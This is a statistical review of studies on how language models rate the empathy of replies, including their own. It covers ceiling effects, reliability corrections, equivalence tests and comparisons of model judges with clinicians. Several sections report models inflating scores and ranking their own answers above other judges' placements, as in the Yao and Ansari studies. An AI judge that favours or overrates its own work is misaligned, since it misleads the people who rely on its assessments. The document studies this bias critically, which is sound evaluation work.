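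The top of the rating scale also limits how much leniency the gap can show. If the scale stops at 3 and human raters give an answer an average of 2.8, the model can overrate that answer by at most 0.2. A lenient model therefore looks better calibrated when humans rate its answers highly.

Measuring the gap as the distance between a model's score and the average human score can create a misleading pattern. Yao and colleagues report that this distance is larger for answers that people disagree about, and conclude that models are least reliable on those answers. But a model that gave every answer a 3 without reading it could show the same pattern. If four people all gave an answer a 3, the gap would be zero. If two gave it a 3 and two gave it a 1, their average would be 2 and the gap would be one point.

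Before paying for the full set of ratings, researchers can do a trial run to check whether the scores spread out. If the scores bunch at the top, the researchers can define the highest score more strictly, or ask both the model and the human raters which of two answers is more empathic.

### Too few raters, and what a correction can do

The third and fourth raters in Yao and colleagues' study scored the same 20 answers. The third gave average scores of 2.35 for affective empathy and 2.65 for cognitive empathy, while the fourth gave 2.75 and 2.25. A model whose self-ratings averaged 2.5 on both would overrate its affective empathy and underrate its cognitive empathy by the third rater's scores, and do the reverse by the fourth's. For the answers to male patients, each group had only one rater, so the "human mean" in those comparisons reflects one colleague's judgment.

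Badawi and colleagues probably also had one expert rate each reply. They report that reviewing a conversation with its ten replies takes 5 to 10 minutes and that all 1,000 conversations take about 80 to 170 hours, which is enough time to review each conversation once. Averaging over so many conversations removes most of the random noise, but the mean gap still depends on how strictly the three experts rate.

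Noise, by contrast, pulls *r* towards zero, even for a perfect judge. If the reliability of both sets of scores is known, Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected *r* = *r* / √(*r*ₛ × *r*ₕ)

Here *r*ₛ is the reliability of the self-ratings and *r*ₕ is the reliability of the human averages. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that would recur if the exercise were repeated. To estimate *r*ₕ, researchers can split each answer's raters into two random halves and correlate the two sets of averages. Since the full set has twice as many raters as each half, they adjust the half-set correlation *q* upwards to 2*q*/(1 + *q*). For example, a correlation of 0.33 between the halves gives a reliability of about 0.5 for the full averages.

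If self-ratings correlate at 0.50 with the averages of four raters, and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the self-ratings (averaged over many runs) and 0.5 for the raters' averages, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.75. Measurement error would limit even a perfect judge to an expected correlation of √0.45 ≈ 0.67 in these data, so the observed 0.50 understates the underlying correlation.

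Contreras compared how wordy 25 models claimed to be with how wordy people found them. The correlation was 0.40, but the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.71.

Such a large correction can be far off. If the human reliability in the invented example were 0.3, the corrected value would be 0.96 instead of 0.75. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* found corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Moss (2026) adds in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* that the standard confidence interval can be too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known exactly. In Contreras's case, the interval around the original 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, which includes zero, so the claims and the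 ratings may be unrelated despite the corrected value of 0.71.

The correction also leaves the mean gap untouched, and it makes no individual self-rating more accurate. (Adjusting the scores themselves takes a separate sample of human ratings.)

### "No significant difference" is not agreement

Yao and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 score GPT-4o's answers, and report that its scores did not differ significantly from the human averages for any group of patients. Each of these tests used only ten answers, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting an average gap about as large as the standard deviation of the individual gaps. It could easily miss a smaller one.

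Claude's cognitive scores were higher than people's in all four groups, with p-values of 0.28, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.10. None is significant alone, but Stouffer's method, which pools the evidence from separate tests, gives a combined p-value of about 0.008. This suggests that Claude does tend to give higher scores. The true combined p-value is probably higher, because the method assumes independent tests and some of the same people rated several groups. Still, four nonsignificant differences in the same direction are weak evidence that Claude agrees with people.

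Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend an equivalence test for this situation. Researchers first choose a range of gaps too small to matter. They then run two tests, one to rule out a true gap above that range and one to rule out a true gap below it. If both tests are significant at the usual 5% level, the gap is negligible by the chosen standard. A shortcut is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean gap lies entirely inside the range.

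Suppose a hospital considers a gap of up to 0.25 points on a five-point scale harmless. A study finds gaps with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With ten answers, the 90% confidence interval for the mean gap runs from −0.25 to 0.45, so the model might still overrate itself by nearly half a point. With 100 answers and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.20, and the hospital can call the gap negligible. The gap would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test in either case.

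The result depends on the chosen range, and researchers who pick it after seeing the data can make almost any gap look harmless. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) ties the range to the smallest effect of interest and provides tools for setting it in advance. For self-ratings, the smallest effect of interest depends on how the ratings are used. A hospital that sends every message rated above a fixed cut-off needs a narrower range than one that only compares models. An equivalence test on the mean gap also doesn't check whether self-ratings and human ratings put the answers in the same order, so Model C would pass it with enough answers.

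## Do models overrate the empathy of answers they wrote themselves?

At least one model did. In *The Biased Oracle*, the study behind the cancer example, GPT-4o rated the affective empathy of its own speeches to patients roughly a third to half a point higher than human readers did, on a scale from 1 to 3. This is the most direct evidence available, although it covers only 40 speeches and four readers. Yao and colleagues also conclude that Claude 3.7 underrates itself, but that conclusion is much weaker because no people rated Claude's speeches, and most of the apparent underrating has a simpler explanation.

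### The speeches and their judges

Yao and colleagues built their prompts from ten combinations of diagnosis and age, such as obesity at 8, pancreatic cancer at 50 and Alzheimer's disease at 85. They used three levels of education for each of the eight adults (a high school diploma or less, a university degree or a medical degree) and only the lowest for the two children, which makes 26 patients. Varying the patients' sex and origin (African, Asian or European) gives six versions of each, or 156 prompts. The prompts don't mention feelings, which leaves the amount of empathy in the answers up to the models.

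GPT-4o and Claude each wrote a speech for every prompt. Both models then scored all 312 speeches for affective and cognitive empathy, so half of each model's scores are blind ratings of its own speeches and half are ratings of the other model's speeches.

The human readers, four members of the research team, rated GPT-4o's speeches to African and European patients with a high school diploma or less, ten for each combination of sex and origin. They gave 100 ratings in all, four for each speech to a woman and one for each speech to a man. They rated no speeches to Asian patients or to anyone with a degree, and none by Claude.

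### GPT-4o's self-ratings were too high

For each group of ten speeches, Yao and colleagues tested whether a model's average score differed from the human average. These are the p-values for affective empathy:

| Patients | Readers per speech | GPT-4o against people | Claude against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| European women | 4 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
| African women | 4 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
| European men | 1 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
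| African men | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o's scores were higher than people's in all four groups. The same was true for cognitive empathy, where every p-value for GPT-4o was also below 0.05. The lowest p-value, for African men, is based on a single reader, but the result for European women is nearly as strong and is based on four.

The average ratings give an estimate of how much GPT-4o overrated its empathy, which the p-values don't measure. The 100 human ratings average 2.33 for affective empathy and 2.47 for cognitive empathy. GPT-4o's self-ratings of all 156 of its speeches average 2.68 and 2.87, about 0.35 and 0.4 points higher. But the human readers saw only the speeches to people with little schooling, and GPT-4o rated those 0.30 points higher for affective empathy than its speeches to people with medical degrees. On the speeches the readers saw, the affective gap was probably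 closer to half a point.

Claude's affective empathy scores for GPT-4o's speeches averaged 2.34, compared with 2.33 for the human ratings. This was closer to the human average than GPT-4o's average for its own speeches, but groups of ten are too small to establish agreement.

These tests compare averages, so they don't show whether GPT-4o can tell which of its speeches people find warmest. There is some reason to doubt that it can, because across all of its speeches, its affective scores and Claude's had a correlation of only 0.28. With a correlation that low, the two sets of scores can't both correlate with the human ratings at more than 0.80, and at least one may correlate far less.

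### Why Claude seems to underrate itself

On the study's website, Yao and colleagues state that GPT-4o inflates its own affective scores by 0.333 points and that Claude deflates its own by 0.256. Both figures compare the average score a model gave its own speeches with the average it gave the other model's. This comparison can't show bias by itself. If GPT-4o's speeches really are warmer than Claude's, both models would score GPT-4o's speeches higher even if they rated fairly.

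Since both models scored both sets, we can check:

| Affective empathy | GPT-4o's speeches | Claude's speeches | Lead of GPT-4o's speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by GPT-4o | 2.679 | 2.346 | 0.333 |
| Scored by Claude | 2.340 | 2.083 | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o's score minus Claude's | 0.339 | 0.263 | 0.076 |

Both judges prefer GPT-4o's speeches by similar amounts. (The lead of 0.257 differs from the website's 0.256 only because of rounding.) So Claude's apparent bias against itself is mostly a preference that GPT-4o shares.

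To separate the possible causes, suppose that each average is a sum of up to three parts. The first is the judge's leniency, *L*, which applies to every text it scores. The second is the quality of the speeches, *Q*. If the judge wrote the speeches, there may also be self-preference, *P*, meaning extra marks beyond what leniency and quality explain. Then:

GPT-4o on its own speeches: *L*(GPT) + *Q*(GPT) + *P*(GPT) = 2.679

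GPT-4o on Claude's speeches: *L*(GPT) + *Q*(Claude) = 2.346

Claude on GPT-4o's speeches: *L*(Claude) + *Q*(GPT) = 2.340

Claude on its own speeches: *L*(Claude) + *Q*(Claude) + *P*(Claude) = 2.083

Subtracting the second line from the first removes GPT-4o's leniency, and subtracting the fourth from the third removes Claude's:

*Q*(GPT) − *Q*(Claude) + *P*(GPT) = 0.333

*Q*(GPT) − *Q*(Claude) − *P*(Claude) = 0.257

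The difference between these two lines no longer contains quality:

*P*(GPT) + *P*(Claude) = 0.076

The two models' self-preference therefore adds up to about 0.08 points, or 0.04 each if they share it equally. This may be noise, because the variances and correlations in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval for the total of very roughly −0.05 to 0.20, which includes zero. That interval treats the two speeches written for the same prompt as independent.

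The same arithmetic applies to GPT-4o's high self-ratings. GPT-4o scored its own speeches 0.339 points higher than Claude did, but it also scored Claude's speeches 0.263 points higher than Claude did. Unless one of the models is biased against itself, GPT-4o's general leniency relative to Claude accounts for at least 0.263 of the 0.339 points, or more than three-quarters. GPT-4o did rate its own speeches higher than people did, but probably mostly because it gives high affective scores to any speech of this kind.

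The calculation assumes that a judge's leniency raises every speech's rating by the same amount, which fails near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's self-ratings were already close to 3, so its true self-preference could be larger than calculated. The calculation also defines quality only as what the two models agree on, and people might not find GPT-4o's speeches warmer than Claude's.

So we can't tell from the study whether Claude underrates itself. Its self-ratings would be almost exactly right if people gave its speeches an average of 2.1, but if the average were 1.8, Claude would be overrating itself too.

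### Cognitive empathy looks more like self-preference

Yao and colleagues call the bias in cognitive empathy minimal and treat affective empathy as the main problem. That is correct by their measure, which is the difference between a model's scores for the two sets of speeches. GPT-4o scored its own speeches 0.032 points higher than Claude's, and Claude scored its own 0.109 points higher than GPT-4o's.

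But these differences run in opposite directions, with each judge rating its own speeches higher for cognitive empathy. The judges had agreed on whose speeches were better for affective empathy. The same subtraction gives a combined self-preference of 0.141 for cognitive empathy, almost twice the affective figure. A rough confidence interval calculated from the reported p-values lies just above zero.

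This is still small, at about 0.07 points per model, and nearly all the cognitive scores were close to the maximum. The difference between a model's scores for its own answers and for a competitor's is not a reliable measure of self-preference, because a large difference can contain almost none and a small one can consist mostly of it.

### The bias that supposedly held in every group

Yao and colleagues also report that the affective biases held consistently across groups of patients. Their figures by schooling and diagnosis allow the same subtraction within each group:

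| Patients | Prompts | Lead of GPT-4o's speeches, scored by GPT-4o | Lead of GPT-4o's speeches, scored by Claude | Combined self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 60 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.184 |
| University degree | 48 | 0.396 | 0.375 | 0.021 |
| Medical degree | 48 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.000 |
| Obesity | 48 | 0.208 | 0.062 | 0.146 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 36 | 0.361 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
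| Heart disease | 36 | 0.333 | 0.611 | −0.278 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 36 | 0.472 | 0.167 | 0.305 |

Both judges scored GPT-4o's speeches higher in every row, but the self-preference varies. It disappears for patients with medical degrees and turns negative for heart disease, where Claude favoured GPT-4o's speeches more than GPT-4o did. Each row has 36 to 60 prompts, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so chance could explain most of the variation.

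The rows for schooling also suggest why Claude's self-ratings looked low. Both judges rated Claude's speeches much less warm when the patient had a medical degree than when the patient had a high school education or less, by 0.46 points in Claude's scores and 0.50 in GPT-4o's. The ratings of GPT-4o's speeches dropped by 0.30 points in GPT-4o's own scores but only 0.08 in Claude's. Claude's supposed bias against itself grew with the patient's education because its speeches became more clinical and both judges scored them lower.

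The human readers saw only speeches to patients with a high school education or less, the row with the largest self-preference of the three. If that figure isn't noise, the gap between GPT-4o's ratings and people's might be smaller for its speeches to university graduates.

### Did people see a bias that the models missed?

The readers gave GPT-4o's speeches to African women lower affective scores than its speeches to European women (p = 0.029). Neither GPT-4o's scores nor Claude's differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.138 and p = 0.075, respectively). Yao and colleagues conclude that the models failed to detect a disparity that was evident to people, which is the most serious claim in the study.

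If that were right, it would be a worse problem than leniency. A hospital can adjust for self-ratings that are half a point too high for everyone, but if the ratings don't drop when the model treats one group worse, they would hide a difference the hospital needs to know about.

The evidence doesn't show that the models missed a difference the human readers noticed. Both models also scored the speeches to African women lower. The difference between the two groups was about 1.1 standard deviations in the human ratings, 0.85 in Claude's scores and 0.7 in GPT-4o's. With only ten speeches in each group, even a true difference as large as the one the readers found would reach significance only about 60% of the time. So we might easily see one p-value just under 0.05 and two just over it even if people and models were responding to the same thing. To show that the models missed something, the researchers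 would have to test whether the human difference was larger than the models' differences.

The human result is also fragile. It is one of six tests comparing the two groups, with people, GPT-4o and Claude each rating both kinds of empathy. A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. The readers also saw the original prompts, which state the patient's sex and origin. They may have read a speech more critically when they knew it was for an African woman, especially if they were looking for bias.

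Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is open to interpretation. GPT-4o may write colder speeches to African women, perhaps because its training data represent them poorly. Or the people and the models may both believe that African women deserve more empathy, and so rate the same words more strictly. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could attach the same speech, with no mention of the patient's origin, to the prompt for a European woman and the prompt for an African woman, then give the two versions to different readers. If the scores differ, the readers' standards explain at least part of the result.

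The study's other claim about reliability, that the models do worst where people disagree, suffers from a small sample as well as the ceiling problem. Disagreement could be measured only for the 20 speeches to women, because the others had just one reader each.

### An earlier test with one psychologist

Researchers had compared models' self-ratings with human ratings before, though not for empathy alone. Moëll (2024), in *Comparing the Efficacy of GPT-4 and Chat-GPT in Mental Health Care*, asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT 18 questions on topics such as depression, anxiety and trauma. Moëll, a clinical psychologist, then rated the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote each one. Each model also rated its own answers.

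| | Psychologist's average | Average self-rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.29 | 9.02 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT | 6.52 | 8.94 | 2.41 |

The psychologist's ratings differed by almost two points between the models. The self-ratings showed almost none of this difference, because the models gave all but three of their answers a 9.

Moëll calls the gap overconfidence and proposes it as a measure of whether a model is fit for clinical use. But a program that printed "9" without reading anything would have had gaps of 0.71 and 2.48, practically the same as the real ones. When self-ratings hardly vary, the gap is about 9 minus the psychologist's score, so it adds almost nothing to that score. ChatGPT's larger gap reflects worse answers, not a more inflated view of them. Moëll partly recognises this, noting that the similar self-ratings might mean the models can't rate their own performance reliably.

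The study also provides little evidence about empathy in particular. One of the answers that earned GPT-4 a 10 was a list of tips for communicating better in a relationship. Moëll praised it for explaining why communication matters and for giving practical advice, and gave ChatGPT's list a 7 because some of its tips were too abstract. Compassion was part of the overall assessment, but there is no separate empathy score to compare with the self-ratings. Moëll also read the two models' answers side by side, which may have widened the gap between their scores. The study doesn't report that the models made any such comparison.

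Moëll acknowledges that one rater and 18 questions provide little evidence. Because neither model rated the other's answers, we can't tell whether the models favored their own answers or would rate any answer generously. The study is best seen as an early sign that models rate their own advice highly almost regardless of its quality.

### What 2026 models add

No study seems to have compared how a 2026 model and humans rate the empathy of the model's answers. The two direct tests used only older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

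*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to testing this. Three people and GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models under test, judged 100 sampled cases of emotional support on criteria that included empathy. Agreement on overall quality was reasonably good (a weighted kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But that figure isn't specific to the replies GPT-5.4 wrote, and agreement on overall quality may not extend to empathy. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), the combined scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini agreed fairly well with a psychologist's on boundaries (an ICC of 0.69) but hardly at all on empathy (0.18).

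*What Users Cannot See* (2026) has self-ratings but no human ratings to compare them with. GPT-5.3 wrote replies to 3,000 posts, each for three personas, and scored them on nine items. A different model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored the same replies 0.1 to 0.5 points higher on average, depending on the item. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3 underrated the empathy of its own replies. Qwen may give higher scores in general, and some of the items, such as amplifying the user's emotions, measure things that a good reply might avoid.

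The best evidence on self-preference in recent models comes from a medical study that did not measure empathy. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions that American physicians had asked on the OpenEvidence platform. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

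Ansari and colleagues compared the rank that a model gave its own answer with the average rank that the seven other judges gave the same answer. Since the answer is the same, its quality can't explain the difference. Leniency can't either, because a judge that likes everything still has to put one answer first and another last. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The outside judges were also moving their own answers up, which pushed the rest down. If we allow for that, a model moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places compared with an impartial judge.)

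GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, so the scores alone would have hidden its apparent preference for its own work. Terra probably scores all answers strictly, including its own. Similarly, a model could rate the empathy of its own answers below the average human rating and still favour them over better answers by others.

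Every judge scored every answer, so averaging the eight differences between a model's own score and the outside average cancels out both leniency and quality. The average difference is 0.17 points, or about 3% of the 0-to-5 scale. In Yao and colleagues' study, the equivalent figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are about 2% of the scale for affective empathy and 3 to 4% for cognitive empathy. The tasks and models differ too much for the comparison to mean much, but the older result at least isn't unusual.

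A model's preference of 0.17 points for its own answers may be harmless if a hospital only wants to know roughly how good an answer is. It matters more when the hospital uses one model to choose between answers by several. Five of the eight models in Ansari and colleagues' study had average scores between 4.08 and 4.33, so even a small preference is enough to rank the judge's own answers above those of several competitors.

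On 200 questions, the judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, when they were told who wrote each answer. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the models respond to familiar features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning, more than to knowing that they wrote the answer. If that also holds for empathy, hiding the author's name from a model won't make its self-ratings impartial. Removing the five criteria and asking only for a ranking also made little difference (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions).

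The preference was about half as large when the models judged whole consultations with a simulated patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation they saw. Consultations resemble emotional support more than single answers to a physician's question do, but the judges still scored them on accuracy and the other four criteria. We don't know whether adding empathy as a criterion would make the preference larger or smaller.

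Ansari and colleagues haven't completed their physician review, so they can't yet say whether a model's own ranking or the outside ranking is closer to expert opinion. In a particular case, a model could be right about its own answer and the other seven judges wrong. But that can't be the general explanation, because when all eight models move their own answers up the same list, most of them must be wrong about where those answers belong.

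## Is the overrating about a model's own answers, or about judging empathy in general?

On current evidence, the overrating is mostly about judging empathy in general. Model judges also give high empathy scores to replies by other models and by human therapists, and any extra points they give their own replies look small by comparison. The simplest test is to remove a judge's own replies and check whether it still scores the rest higher than people do.

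### Leniency towards other writers

Badawi and colleagues ran this test on their mental health conversations, leaving out each judge's scores for its own replies or a closely related model's. The remaining replies came from eight models and the original counselling data. All four judges still rated empathy well above the clinical experts on the five-point scale:

| Judge | Gap for empathy | Gap for informativeness | ICC(C,1) for empathy (95% interval) | ICC(A,1) for empathy |
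|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.82 | +0.46 | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.70 | +0.12 | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.64 | −0.10 | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | +0.58 | −0.14 | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 |

The informativeness scores serve as a control. The experts' average scores for informativeness and empathy were almost the same, about 4.0, so the judges had equal room to overrate both. The judges overrated empathy by 0.69 points on average but informativeness by only 0.08, and two judges scored informativeness slightly lower than the experts did. So apart from GPT-4o, which scored everything too high, the judges overrated empathy and helpfulness (0.43 to 0.75 points) rather than every quality. The instructions define helpfulness as reducing the user's distress.

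The ICC(C,1) values suggest that the judges rank writers well, but they depend heavily on the original replies. The reported averages imply that the experts gave these replies only about 2.8 for empathy, compared with 3.62 to 4.60 for the nine models. A judge that notices this one difference already gets much of the ranking right. If we recalculate using only the models' replies, ICC(C,1) drops to roughly 0.6 for three of the judges and 0.76 for Claude. (These figures are approximate because some averages in the appendix don't quite match the main results.)

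This probably also explains the wide intervals. Badawi and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing nine writers at random from the full set of nine, with repeats allowed. About a third of these draws contain none of the original replies, which lowers the agreement.

By the same kind of subtraction, the judges gave the original replies between 3.4 and 4.4, about a point more than the experts on average. Their leniency therefore isn't limited to text by models. (Not all of this text is purely human, though, because ChatGPT had rephrased part of the counselling data.)

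### What the excluded scores show

Badawi and colleagues also report the scores that they left out of the comparison. GPT-4o was the only judge that had literally written some of the replies. The other three each had a sibling among the writers: Claude 3.5 Haiku for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o mini for o4-mini. Here are the average empathy scores for those four writers:

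| Writer | Experts | Same or sibling judge | Gap | Other three judges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 5.00 | +0.40 | 4.96 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.31 | 4.94 | +0.63 | 4.97 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.30 | 4.95 | +0.65 | 4.95 | +0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.82 | 4.85 | +1.03 | 4.79 | +0.97 |
| Average | 4.26 | 4.94 | +0.68 | 4.92 | +0.66 |

GPT-4o overrated its own replies by 0.40 points and other writers' replies by 0.82. The gap for its own replies could not have been larger, because the experts had given them 4.60 and the highest possible rating was 5. GPT-4o gave nearly every one of its replies a 5, so the smaller gap doesn't show that it was harder on itself.

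Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated its sibling, Haiku, by 1.03 points and the other writers by 0.64. This gap is weak evidence of favouritism, because the other three judges overrated Haiku by almost as much. Something about Haiku's replies appealed to all four judges more than to the experts.

Each judge and each writer appears exactly once among the "same or sibling" scores, so comparing the bottom row's two averages cancels out differences in the judges' leniency and the replies' quality. The averages differ by only 0.02 points. This can't rule out self-preference, because every score in the comparison except those for Haiku is 4.91 or higher, which left judges almost no room to favour their own replies. OpenAI also made two of the judges and two of the writers, so some of the "other" judges are closely related to the writers. But the table does show that judges can overrate the empathy of unrelated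 replies by two thirds of a point.

### Therapists check the judges

Two smaller comparisons with clinicians also found that models rate leniently. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven open models write therapy sessions, with one copy of each model playing the therapist and another the client. Two psychotherapists and a panel of four other models then scored 35 of these sessions on nine therapist skills, including emotional validation and reflective listening. The psychotherapists' averages ranged from 11.3 to 15.3 out of 18, while the panel's scores were close to the maximum. None of the models on the panel had written any of the sessions, so a preference for their own writing can't explain the difference.

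The ranking wasn't reliable here either. The panel ranked Nemotron's sessions second and Qwen 2.5's among the lowest two, but the psychotherapists ranked Nemotron's second from last and Qwen 2.5's tied for second with Mistral's. Each position depends on just five sessions, and the two psychotherapists agreed only moderately (an ICC of 0.45), so neither order is very trustworthy. Vu and colleagues also don't give separate results for empathy.

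Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, compared replies by real therapists with replies by GPT-5.2 at the same moments in German therapy sessions. Eleven mental health professionals rated ten pairs without knowing who had written which reply, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored the same pairs. One of the scales, "interpersonal effectiveness", covers warmth, empathy and therapeutic presence and runs from 1 to 7:

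| Replies by | Professionals | o3-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 3.49 | 4.40 | +0.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.23 | 6.50 | +1.27 |

The judge, o3-mini, overrated both the therapists' replies and GPT-5.2's, but overrated GPT-5.2's by 0.36 points more. OpenAI makes both models, so the gap could reflect a bias toward the style of OpenAI's models. It could also easily be chance, because the judge's scores for the ten therapist replies varied a lot (a standard deviation of 1.65). On a larger set of 320 moments, o3-mini gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies 6.45 and GPT-5.2's 6.37, which doesn't suggest much bias toward OpenAI's models.

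Kamber and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is reliable for ranking, because its scores for interpersonal effectiveness had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the professionals' scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the correlation pools all 20 replies, as it probably does. If both the judge and the professionals ranked all ten GPT-5.2 replies above all ten therapist replies, but ordered the replies within each group at random, the expected rank correlation would still be about 0.75. A judge could therefore come close to 0.81 by preferring long, polished replies to short ones. On the larger set, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' averaged 30.

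### When a model came close to the experts

The most favourable evidence for model judges comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds. Experts, crowd workers and models judged the support by answering 21 questions drawn from four frameworks, some existing and some new. Each framework had its own set of conversations. Three experts and three models judged every conversation, but the main results use only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

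Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a quadratically weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one. Kappa also drops when one rater consistently gives higher ratings than another, so a lenient judge can't get a high kappa just by getting the order right. The median kappa was 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, 0.58 between pairs of experts, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts.

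These figures slightly overstate how well Gemini did relative to the experts. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median answer of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's answer, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a fourth, equally good expert would agree with a panel of three at a kappa of roughly 0.68. By this standard, Gemini was clearly better than the crowd workers but not quite as good as another expert.

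Agreement also depended on the question:

| Question about the support | Experts with each other (median) | Gemini with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Did it show understanding of the person's feelings? (labelled "empathy") | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Did it express warmth, compassion or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Would it make the person feel cared for? | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Did it validate the person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 |
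| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Gemini was good at spotting warmth and validation but poor at spotting dismissal. This is worrying in a judge of emotional support because a reply can contain warm words and still be dismissive. One supporter responded to a painful story by saying that everybody wishes things were different, which the experts read as dismissive. Crowd workers found such cases hard too. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding.

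It isn't clear why Gemini agreed with the experts on the level of ratings so much better than the judges in Badawi and colleagues' study did. People had written the support in all 200 conversations Gemini rated, so fewer replies may have been near the top of the scale. The questions were mostly narrower than a single rating of empathy, and Gemini's instructions included worked examples. Gemini was also a stronger model than most of Badawi and colleagues' judges. Because the studies differ in all these ways, we can't tell which differences mattered.

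### Why rankings look better than scores

Model judges usually look best when they choose between two replies, and there is a simple reason for this. To the earlier sum of leniency, quality and self-preference, add a part for features that the judge likes more than people do:

score = *L* + *q* + *w* × *f* + *P* × *o* + noise

*L* and *P* are again leniency and self-preference, and *q* is the rating that people would give. The amount of the feature, such as stock phrases of warmth, is *f*, and *w* is how much extra credit the judge gives for it. If the judge wrote the reply, *o* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For two replies A and B, the difference between the scores is

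(*q*A − *q*B) + *w* × (*f*A − *f*B) + *P* × (*o*A − *o*B) + noise

When a judge chooses between two replies, its leniency cancels out. Extra credit for stock phrases cancels out only if both replies contain equally many of them, and self-preference can still affect the choice if the judge wrote one of the replies.

For the *HEART* (2026) benchmark, people and models each wrote the next message in 300 emotional-support conversations, and judges picked the better of two messages. The model judges came from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and didn't judge messages by their own families. Over 1,125 comparisons, they agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. Coin flips would agree 50% of the time. The close match is more striking because the models had a scoring guide and the people didn't.

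So once leniency cancels out, the models choose about as well as another person would. On pairs where the human judges had no clear consensus, the models' agreement with people fell to 61.3%. When the models disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic messages, such as an apology for how the person feels and a remark that it sounds tough. *HEART* doesn't report how often this happened.

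The models also agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. If two models each matched the human choice 78.7% of the time and their disagreements with it were unrelated, they would agree with each other only about 66% of the time (0.787² + 0.213² ≈ 0.66). The models must therefore often disagree with people on the same pairs. Some of this overlap may reflect good judgment, since the human choice on a close pair could easily have gone the other way, but a shared preference for generic warmth would produce the same pattern.

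Averaging, as in Badawi and colleagues' comparison of writers, is another reason why rankings can look good. Their error figures let us work out the correlation for single replies. The variance of the gaps is the mean squared error minus the square of the mean gap, so

*r* = [*V*(judge) + *V*(experts) − (mean squared error − mean gap²)] / [2 × *SD*(judge) × *SD*(experts)]

For GPT-4o, this gives a correlation of (0.603² + 0.975² − (1.391 − 0.817²)) / (2 × 0.603 × 0.975) ≈ 0.50. The other three judges' correlations are between 0.46 and 0.50. These are well below what the comparison of writers suggests, though noise in the experts' scores also lowers them. The judges could be of some use to a developer choosing between nine models, but much less to a program choosing between two drafts of one message.

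### What self-preference could add

GPT-4o rated its own speeches to patients highly mostly because it was lenient, and it was also lenient towards Claude's speeches. Self-preference could still add to this leniency, and researchers have found it in other tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) had eight models choose between pairs of answers and found that GPT-4 significantly favoured its own.

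As with the speeches, a model may favour its own answers because they are better. In mathematics, researchers can allow for this by checking which answers are correct and counting only a preference for the model's own wrong answers as bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which examines open-ended tasks, reports that a large study of self-preference concentrated on verifiable tasks for this or a similar reason. Empathy has no answer key, so the closest equivalent is to measure how often a model chooses its own reply when people preferred the other one.

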